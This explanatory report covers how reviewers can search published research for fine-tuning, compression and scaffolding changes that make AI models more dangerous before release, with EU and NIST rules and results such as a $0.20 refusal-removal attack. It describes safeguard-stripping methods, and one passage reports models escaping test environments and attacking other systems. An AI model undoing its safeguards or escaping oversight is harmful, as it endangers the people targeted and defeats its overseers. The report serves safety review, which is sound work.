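# Searching published research for known hazardous modifications of AI systems before release

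## What is a hazardous transformation, and why look for it before release?

A hazardous transformation is a change to an AI model, or to the software around it, that makes the resulting system more able or more willing to cause serious harm. Further training can do this, and so can connecting the model to a web browser. Researchers have published many such changes, with measurements of their effects on particular models. Anyone reviewing a new model before its release can search the literature for changes that made similar models more dangerous and check whether they have the same effect on the new one. A transformation is "known" if somebody had publicly documented it by the date of the review.

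The search is worthwhile because people often use a different system from the one developers tested. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, calls this the key flaw in earlier assessments of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Those assessments covered only the released version, reporting how often it refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker can retrain it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) extends the point to copies that other people have retrained, merged, compressed or built into agents, since a good result for the original is weak evidence about any of them. Such copies account for a good deal of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, to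 fine-tuned models, 16% to models with additional pretraining and 4% to compressed ones.

### What there is to change

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, typically billions of them, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the function predicts text well. Developers then usually train the model further, rewarding it for answering helpfully and for refusing dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. These trained refusals come from the same parameters as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not from a separate component, and later training can weaken or remove them.

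The model is also only one part of the system. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, a system in which a model works together with a content filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes safeguards (measures meant to prevent harmful use) that are built into the model's parameters from those that an operator runs around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Anyone running a private copy of the model can leave the filters off.

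Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and it has become cheap. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, cite a method called LoRA that cut the number of parameters to train on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, by a factor of about 10,000 with no apparent loss of quality. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. One quantization method fits two to three times as many parameters on the same machine as the usual 16-bit format. People also combine models. For example, they can combine one fine-tuned for a language with another fine-tuned for a task, both built on the same base, to make a third that performs the task in that language.

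Some changes to an AI system don't alter the model's parameters. With retrieval, software fetches documents and places them in the model's input, so the model can use facts it didn't learn in training. A scaffold is software that lets a model plan, call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. It sends the model a task, then repeatedly runs the command in the model's reply, returns the result and asks for the next step.

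### The definition

Write *S* for the system under review, *T* for a change and *T*(*S*) for the system that results. Let *H* be a stated measure of hazard. Then *T* is a hazardous transformation of *S* when

*H*(*T*(*S*)) > *H*(*S*)

The test is based on the effect of the change, regardless of technique or motive. The result also depends on *S*. Removing refusals from a model with no knowledge of virology does little to help a would-be bioterrorist, but doing the same to a model with more of that knowledge may help a lot.

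Chan and colleagues define hazard as the severity and prevalence of sources of harm, and risk as the product of hazard, exposure (how far people come into contact with the hazard) and vulnerability (how badly it hurts them when they do). A reviewer can measure at least the severity in tests before release. Exposure and vulnerability depend on conditions in the outside world, such as vaccine stocks and unpatched servers.

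The reviewer compares *H* separately for each type of harm, because a total across all of them could hide a rise in one behind a fall in another. Finding a flaw in software and troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, for example, are different skills, and a change can improve one without affecting the other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's risk framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately. Wallace and colleagues also ran separate training and tests for biology and cybersecurity.

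The measure also needs a rule for counting refusals. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0 on one set of biology questions because, Wallace and colleagues explain, it refused to answer. Removing the refusals therefore appears to increase hazard enormously when measured by raw score, but adds almost nothing when the baseline is a model whose refusals have already been removed. Either convention is defensible, but a reviewer who switches between them partway through will get meaningless results.

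What the review wants in the end is a worst case. Let *K*(*b*, *a*) be the set of known transformations that an actor with budget *b* and access *a* can carry out, including the option of leaving the system alone. The quantity of interest is

max *H*(*T*(*S*)), over all *T* in *K*(*b*, *a*)

Suppose a system scores 20 on some cyber measure, a documented $300 fine-tune lifts it to 35, and a documented $2 million training run lifts it to 60. The relevant score is 35 for a hobbyist and 60 for a well-funded criminal group, so it can't be determined without specifying the actor. The actor's budget also has to be limited, because someone with unlimited money could train a model from scratch and would not need *S*. Wallace and colleagues specified a technically skilled actor who could collect specialised data and spend perhaps seven figures in US dollars on computing, but could not build a model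 of that level from scratch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that similarly prepares the version it tests to allow for tools and scaffolding that a particular threat actor might use.

An attacker's budget includes skill, data and hardware as well as money, and the amount needed to modify a model changes over time. Chan and colleagues rank potential attackers by what they would gain from an attack, minus the resources it would take. When fine-tuning takes fewer resources, the net gain rises for all of them, and more of them would benefit from attacking. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that defenders benefit too. They argue that attackers gain more on balance, but they haven't measured this. The resources needed also fall when someone uploads a modified model, because others then only have to download it.

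Changes can also be combined, so *K* should contain both single steps and sequences, such as fine-tuning a model, then compressing it, then adding tools. Even when the worst case is high, a new release adds little risk if the same actor could get the same result from a model already in circulation. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to this comparison with existing models for gpt-oss, since OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

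### Four ways for hazard to rise

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that somebody else built. They describe two ways such developers raise risk. The first is improving the model's capabilities. Citing a survey by Davidson and colleagues, the paper reports that most of the techniques examined improved test performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The second is removing or evading safeguards, which gives users access to capabilities the model already had.

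Two more effects should be listed separately. A change can alter behavioural tendencies, meaning what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions a model that was trained to give insecure coding advice and then produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. A change can also extend a system's reach. For example, a model that could only write a correct attack command can run it once it is placed in a scaffold with a terminal.

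One change often has several of these effects. A browser, for example, gives the system new knowledge and also lets it act on websites. The effects are worth separating because they show up on different tests. New capability shows up on a knowledge exam but not in a count of refusals, and lost refusals don't show up on the exam. Neither test would have caught the coding model unless the tester happened to ask about something other than code.

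### Three awkward cases

A transformation can be hazardous even if nobody intends it to be. If a company fine-tunes a model on medical questions for use in clinics and the training happens to weaken refusals, *H* rises on any measure that counts harmful requests answered, so the change is a hazardous transformation. Williams and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, widely used training sets weakened safety training by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a patch for the problem, treats published fine-tunes as a supply-chain risk because the next user inherits the weakened safeguards.

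Compression is harder to classify. Suppose a quantized model loses some ability but can now run offline on a phone. If *H* is a test score, it has fallen, yet someone with a phone and no server could never run the original and can run the compressed version. *H* could include the number of possible users, which would fit the word "prevalence" in Chan's definition. It is simpler to let *H* measure what the system can do and to record compression as a fall in the required budget. The formula then covers this case without changes, because the phone owner's set *K*(*b*, *a*) contained nothing usable before compression and now contains something.

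A jailbreak is a clever prompt, such as a forbidden request broken up into innocent-looking steps. Williams and colleagues list prompting among downstream modifications, along with tool use and scaffolding. Under the definition above, a prompt that a user merely types is not a modification, because it leaves the parameters, filters and tools unchanged. Jailbreaks therefore belong inside *H*(*S*), and the reviewer should measure the unmodified system under the strongest prompts available. Otherwise, every later fine-tune will look worse than it is, because the reviewer will attribute to it hazard that a good prompt would already have exposed. Standing instructions that a customer writes into a product are part of the system, so editing them does count as a modification.

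### Who makes the change

An attacker increases the hazard on purpose, while a careless customer increases it as a side effect of pursuing something else. The developer can also increase it by updating the model or adding a new tool. Williams and colleagues leave that case out because they are asking whom to regulate downstream, but the formula covers it. For example, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testing found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm.

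What each of them can do depends on access.

| Access | What the user can change | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or programming interface | The input; a customer building a product can also add instructions, retrieval, tools and a scaffold | Monitor use, filter, limit, cut off the user, update or withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning service | The parameters, through training that the provider runs | Inspect the training data, test the result, revoke access |
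| Downloaded weights | Everything, including numerical precision and filters | Nothing, for that copy |

The middle row is less secure than it looks. Toh and Jain describe an attack through a fine-tuning service as detectable and revocable. They are right that it is revocable, but they overstate how detectable it is. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly trained OpenAI's GPT-4 through its fine-tuning service to act on harmful instructions. Downloaded weights do have one advantage for honest users, who can examine the modified model more closely than customers of a fine-tuning service can.

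It is uncertain how much harm these modifications have caused. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury back to a modification. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to one exception, modified image generators, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, there is firmer evidence about how many modified models are available than about the harm they cause. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies. These are counts of repositories sorted by an AI classifier, and they don't show whether or how anyone used the models.

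### Why before release

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but people who have downloaded it can keep their copies and share them. Modified versions persist too. 10a Labs found that after an original is deleted, compressed copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that copies spread across borders, beyond the reach of any one regulator. A late discovery is bad but fixable for a hosted model, whereas the review before release is the developer's last chance to withhold an open-weight model.

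The main reason to start with known transformations is that testing them takes less time and money than discovering new ones, which requires searching a huge space. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and that the choice of data also matters a great deal. They call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. Running a single attack, however, may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. From a published result, a reviewer can learn which part of the space to search, which models the change worked on and roughly what it took. The reviewer then mainly has to check whether it works on the model under review. Attackers can read the same papers, and those without the skill to invent a method will presumably start with published ones.

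A list also guards against forgetfulness. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend checklists of known risk sources, arguing that safety engineering has to assume people make mistakes and that a list makes them much less likely to overlook something. They warn that their own catalogue is incomplete, and Williams and colleagues doubt that any developer can foresee every modification. The formula has the same limit because *K* holds only published changes, so even a perfectly measured maximum over *K* is a lower bound on what the actor could achieve.

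## What do current rules and company policies ask reviewers to search for?

The most detailed official instructions come from the European Union. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to look for outside information about their models' risks, and to test the models with tools attached and against attempts to remove their safeguards. The companies largely decide how and where to look. A draft from the US government recommends many of the same tests, but it doesn't describe a literature search either.

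### The law and the voluntary Code

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, places four duties on developers of the most advanced models under Article 55(1), according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025). They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The duties currently cover models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). CSET notes that the Act is vague about how developers should do any of this, and the duty to assess risk doesn't settle whether anyone has to read published papers.

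The Code gives more detail than the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared it as a voluntary tool, and companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

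A company that has not signed the Code must still obey the Act. For such a company, skipping a step in the Code is not automatically illegal, but regulators would have to assess whether what it did instead satisfies Article 55. CSET expects the Code to show non-signatories how much depth and rigour regulators want from them too.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The subjects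 included external testing and monitoring after release, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). A developer that claims to have reviewed the literature may therefore be asked for evidence of that review.

The first serious test of these powers concerns security failures in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Formal investigations of both companies may open in December or January, according to anonymous Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για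 κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says it has only sent questions and is assessing the replies.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies before release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so specialists doubt that it covers these incidents. A Commission official disagrees, at least where a model escapes its test environment and the escape affects the EU market. The dispute matters less for the reviews discussed here, because signatories of the Code agree to finish a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also agree to give the AI Office a report on the assessment by then, with a possible extension of 15 business days.

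### The duty to search

Measure 3.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to searching for "model-independent information" about each systemic risk. Under the glossary, this means data, research findings and other material that help a company assess several models rather than one in particular. The measure's eight examples of how to gather it are, in order, web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and surveys of the public.

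The search is compulsory, but the literature review is optional because the list begins with "such as" and joins its items with "and/or". A company that interviewed six experts and read no papers could claim to have complied. The AI Office could object that the breadth and depth of the search must be "appropriate" for the risk, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating it. Six interviews seem too few if researchers have already published dozens of experiments on the same risk.

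A paper about stripping the refusals from one particular model may not count as model-independent, because its finding concerns that model, although it may well inform the assessment of others. This makes little practical difference, because Measure 2.1 separately requires signatories to consider relevant information about "similar models" when they draw up their list of risks. Under the glossary, a model is similar if the company assumes, from public or private information, that its capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools are materially the same. A published attack on a competitor's model can therefore enter the assessment either as model-independent information or as information about a similar model.

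Measure 3.2 also gives companies an indirect reason to read the literature. It requires model evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond what is already best practice. A company probably can't know where the forefront lies without following published work.

### Which modifications the Code names

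Appendix 1.3.3 lists sources of risk that depend on how a developer configures and distributes a model. They include access to tools (including other AI models), computing power, the level of human oversight, the release strategy and interactions with other AI systems. The list also includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which covers fine-tuning that destroys trained refusals.

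These entries would make reasonable headings for a literature search, but neither the appendix nor the rest of the chapter mentions quantization or model merging. A reviewer who searched only for the listed items would find papers on agents and refusal removal, but could miss a paper showing that compression weakens a safeguard. The list is expressly non-exhaustive, so a reviewer may add to it.

The glossary's definition of "model" covers more than the list. Generally, it includes all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. An assessment of only the public release would therefore be incomplete. The definition doesn't specify who must have made the other versions. On a natural reading, a compressed copy that a third party uploaded and many people downloaded would count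 as "used widely", though the AI Office may interpret it differently.

The chapter applies to models, not whole AI systems. In an introductory recital, however, signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software the model may be built into, and the computing resources available when it runs.

### From the search to the test

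Measure 3.2 provides that the information gathered under Measure 3.1, including any search results, will inform the design of the evaluations. Appendix 3 sets conditions for the evaluations.

Suppose a reviewer finds a paper in which researchers removed the refusals from a similar model for a few hundred dollars. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the company's own risk scenario. Elicitation here means technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do, and the appendix mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolding and tools as methods. If the scenario's attacker has a few hundred dollars and some skill, evaluators have to achieve at least what that attacker could, so asking the released model questions and counting its refusals isn't enough.

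This comes close to the worst case defined earlier, except that the Code lets the company choose the attacker's budget and access. For the rules on protecting a model from theft, the glossary describes an outside group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but it gives no such figures for people who might misuse the model. A company that bases its scenarios on amateurs can therefore run weaker tests than OpenAI ran on gpt-oss with a well-funded attacker in mind. It would have to defend that choice, because signatories must justify why they consider the risk acceptable.

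Evaluators also have to match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including the tools and scaffolds planned for it and those currently used with similar models. Those used with similar models count only if the company knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. On its own, this condition would give companies a reason not to look. The duty to search in Measure 3.1 reduces that incentive, because a company would have trouble claiming not to know about a popular scaffold that it should have found in an ordinary web search. A scaffold that exists only in a research paper is probably not "currently used" in this sense, but it would still matter if the relevant attackers could build it from the paper.

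Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test whether their safeguards work under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. They must also consider how far people have already circumvented, deactivated or subverted the safeguards, and how likely the safeguards' effectiveness is to change. If other developers have used the same safeguard, much of the evidence of its past failures will be in published research.

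The amount of testing depends on how much the company's case for safety relies on the safeguard. If a company argues that its model is acceptable because it refuses requests for help with weapons, the refusals need thorough adversarial testing. If it argues that the model lacks the knowledge to help, testing the refusals matters less and measuring the model's knowledge matters more. Measure 5.1 also requires companies to consider their distribution strategy when choosing safeguards. An argument that relies on the developer's output filter fails for an open-weight model, because users can run the model without the filter.

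Two provisions affect what a reviewer can do in the time available. Under the first, evaluation teams should have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that they do not have to remove the safeguards themselves. Under the second, they should have time to design, debug and analyse their tests. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, but sets no separate period for reading.

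Finally, signatories must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that somebody later defeats. A search could supply numbers for all three, such as how much earlier models of the same type improved after other people modified them.

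### When a company has to look again

The chapter separates a company's Framework, which describes how it manages risk in general, from the Model Report on a particular model. Measure 1.3 covers revisions of the Framework, and Measure 7.6 covers revisions of the Model Report.

| Event | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| The company materially changes a released model, for example through more training, new tools or more computation per answer | Update the Model Report; for a deliberate change, finish the new assessment before releasing it |
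| A serious incident or near miss undermines the case for the model, even if it involved a similar model | Update the Model Report within a reasonable time |
| New developments suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate | Update the Model Report within a reasonable time |
| Six months pass, for one of the company's most capable models | Give the AI Office an updated report, subject to exceptions |
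| Safeguards become materially less effective, or are likely to | Reassess the Framework |
| Twelve months pass after release | Reassess the Framework |

Neither list explicitly includes the publication of a new attack. It could qualify as a "development" or as a sign that safeguards have weakened, but only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the attack undermines its case, which requires knowing about the attack. A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, even if other people have learned how to modify the model in the meantime. The general duty to update still applies in that case, but the company no longer has to check on a fixed schedule.

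Several provisions make it more likely that the company will notice a known hazardous modification. Measure 3.5 suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums, and requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable model versions and the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Except in unusual cases, a company can't block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Measure 9.1 goes further than Measure 3.1 in one respect, because it says that signatories *will* review other sources such as research papers, media reports and incident databases. But the review has the narrower purpose of identifying serious incidents, and a laboratory demonstration that harmed nobody doesn't count as one.

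New research can also end a company's exemption from independent external testing. Signatories may skip this testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A model released before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A paper showing that a cheap modification makes the old model dangerous could provide such grounds. The company would then have six months to find another reference model or do the testing it had skipped.

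### What the Code leaves open

The chapter doesn't specify which databases or search terms to use for the literature review. It also doesn't specify whether to include unreviewed preprints, blog posts or model pages on Hugging Face, where people describe modifications that never appear in a journal. It sets no target for recall, the share of all relevant publications that a search finds, so a search that found only a fifth of them could comply.

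It also doesn't require a record of excluded papers. If a reviewer discards a paper because its model was too small or its effect too weak, and doesn't note the reason, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer judged the paper irrelevant or never saw it. Measure 10.1 comes closest to requiring such a record. It commits signatories to keep track of the processes and "key decisions" in their risk assessments, so that they can show the AI Office on request how they followed the chapter. A decision to leave a known attack out of the tests could reasonably count as a key decision, but a list of search queries probably wouldn't. Companies also don't have to keep any of this material in one place.

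The Model Report has similar limits. Measure 7.3 requires it to describe how the company ran each relevant evaluation, how the company elicited the model's abilities, and how the risks with safeguards compare with those of the fully elicited model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. This gives the AI Office a good deal of detail about the tests the company ran, but much less help in spotting tests it should have run and didn't, unless the Office knows the literature independently.

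Whether it does is uncertain. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting warned in a statement published with the final Code that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a technical foresight unit to do it. According to Mätzler, the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, which would help with part of the problem.

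### The American draft

The US counterpart is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from NIST, the federal standards agency. It covers only deliberate misuse, so it is less useful for a customer's fine-tune that accidentally weakens refusals, until someone exploits the weakness.

The draft defines a dual-use foundation model as one that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model still qualifies if it comes with safeguards against such use. A developer therefore needs some idea of what modification can achieve to decide whether the guidelines apply.

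Like the Code, the draft recommends evidence from similar models already in use. Practice 1.2 recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before training. Each profile identifies an attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. Developers should base the profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and plan how to add new ones as research reveals new risks. They should also document how they selected the profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate. The EU chapter has no equally direct request for this justification. However, the draft's recommendation concerns coverage of threats, and a developer could satisfy it without counting how many relevant papers a search had missed.

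NIST's Practice 4.1 recommends that evaluators get the best performance they can from a model by adjusting prompts, adding scaffolds or fine-tuning it. If they have fewer resources than a real attacker, they should allow for the gap when they interpret the results. The EU chapter is stricter because signatories must match the attacker. NIST's approach is easier for small developers to follow, but it depends on an honest estimate of how much better the attacker would have done. Published results on similar models are one of the few sources of such an estimate.

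Practice 4.2 recommends that red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, work at each level of access an attacker might have, from an ordinary programming interface to the model's parameters, and find the lowest level at which they succeed. Developers should give the team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. Attackers can read published papers, so a team that hasn't seen the published attacks on the model has less information than the practice recommends. The draft also recommends that developers consider what may become public about ways around the safeguards, whether they would hear of it before everyone else, and how quickly they could respond. They usually can't respond once the weights have been downloaded. Practice 5.3 accordingly suggests a margin of safety for what attackers learn after release about misusing or augmenting the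 model.

NIST appears never to have finalised AI 800-1. It took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no later step. The agency has since moved on to other titles in the series, including NIST AI 800-4, which organises findings from workshops and a systematic literature review. NIST is therefore familiar with such reviews, although the practices in AI 800-1 don't call for them.

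### What companies have to write down and publish

Company policies matter because the Code leaves many choices to companies. A signatory's Framework must contain a high-level description of its processes for assessing and mitigating risk, the points in development that trigger extra tests, and the criteria for accepting a risk, but it doesn't have to include a search protocol. The AI Office receives the full Framework and the Model Report, which may be redacted only where national security law requires it.

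The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and lets them remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. If a public document doesn't mention a literature search, that is only weak evidence that the company didn't do one. The company may have searched thoroughly and left the search out of its summary, perhaps because a list of the attacks that worried it most would help attackers.

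A published test is stronger evidence, but only of what a company tested. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, for example, shows that the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Such a result doesn't show how many other published modifications a company considered or why it set them aside. An outsider would need the list the testers chose from to judge that.

The available evidence from before the Code took effect gives little reason to assume such lists existed. In July 2025, CSET cited one review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Other assessments found that companies had almost never defined the level of risk they would accept. Those findings are more than a year old, and most large developers have since signed the Code, which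 requires both the testing and a defined level of acceptable risk.

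## What has research shown about fine-tuning and retraining?

Further training can weaken a model's refusals, change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training, and restore knowledge that developers deliberately left out. Weakened refusals are the best documented of these effects and the cheapest to produce. In 2023, researchers spent less than $0.20 to remove most of the refusals from a commercial OpenAI model. Misbehaviour on unrelated subjects is harder to predict, because the same training set affects some models strongly and others hardly at all. Restoring missing knowledge takes the most training, but published cost estimates are still around $100 or less, though these are for models far smaller than the leading ones.

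### Why refusals go before knowledge

In ordinary fine-tuning, the training set pairs each prompt *x* with a desired reply *y*. An algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

*L*(θ) = −average of log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ)

where *p*(*y* | *x*; θ) is the probability that the model produces *y* when given *x*. If the training set contains no harmful requests, *L* doesn't depend on how the model answers them. An adjustment that lowers *L* may therefore also make the model less likely to refuse a request for help with a weapon, and nothing in the procedure prevents this.

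The model's knowledge usually survives the same process. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier research for why safety is lost more easily. One is that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, so a small change in how replies begin can defeat it. Another is that refusals depend on a small fraction of the parameters. A third is that the original training used far more data than the safety training did, so the model returns towards its earlier behaviour when training resumes. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead describes refusal as a routing mechanism that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts, which would explain why safety is easy to lose but possible to recover.

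These explanations fit an older finding by Jain and colleagues, quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), that fine-tuning rarely alters what a model can do and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top. If so, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model should give longer-lasting protection than teaching the model to refuse.

### Removing refusals on purpose

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories based on the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of answers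 graded 5.

| Training set | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 examples designed to weaken refusals, with no openly harmful text | 0%, up to 87.3% | 0%, up to 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
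| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | Not applicable | 0%, 18.8% |

The $0.20 attack used ten openly harmful examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The starting percentages vary because each training set had its own standing instructions, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training. The worst grade means that a model carried out a forbidden instruction, whether or not the answer would have been of real use to a criminal.

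Inspecting customers' training data offered little protection in 2023. In tests by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's checks on uploaded data flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples. GPT-4, used as a checker, flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. However, neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged the ten examples without openly harmful text. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing, and the company may have tightened its checks since.

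### Losing refusals by accident

Developers use popular training sets such as Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct to make models more helpful. Qi and colleagues trained models on each set for a single pass, using the settings officially recommended for Llama, and the models still became more willing to carry out harmful instructions. More aggressive settings generally increased this willingness further. Longer training did not necessarily increase it, perhaps because too much training also damaged the models' ability to answer.

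In both models and with every ordinary training set, fine-tuning weakened safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than those in other categories. A reviewer who tested a customer's fine-tune only with questions about biological weapons could therefore miss much of the change.

Later studies have found accidental safety losses of very different sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite work by Rim and colleagues in which ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51% in one common type of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a far larger loss in one of the models it examined, Kimi-Audio. After fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers, the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by about 53 percentage points on one test, while its accuracy on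 a reasoning test fell by only 5.3 points. This supports the idea that refusals can disappear while most of the underlying ability remains, because a model that had become worse at everything would not show this pattern.

These results vary too widely for a reviewer to take a typical figure from the literature and apply it to a new model. The figures also don't show whether newer models resist better. *TamperBench* (2026) responds to this problem with a set of standard tests for changes to open-weight models. It reports that studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success. It tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of attack. Comparing two models under the same attack is much more informative than comparing a percentage from a 2023 study with one from a 2026 study.

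### Defences that protect refusals

The simplest defence is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such examples to their 100 openly harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 examples cut the share from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning. A company can impose this defence on customers of its fine-tuning service, and a careful user of an open-weight model can adopt it, but an attacker with the weights will leave the added examples out.

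Other researchers have tried to build resistance into the weights themselves. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced a method called TAR. They reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where each step updates the parameters once. O'Brien and colleagues report that two later groups found TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

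O'Brien and colleagues tested a different method, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. Fine-tuning on harmless data, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, so an innocent customer could undo it without noticing.

A claim that a defence survived a certain number of steps applies only to the attacks its inventors tried. Researchers are still studying why such protection wears off, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines this question. For each defence in their evidence table, reviewers should record how long the longest attack ran and whether anyone other than the inventors has tested the defence.

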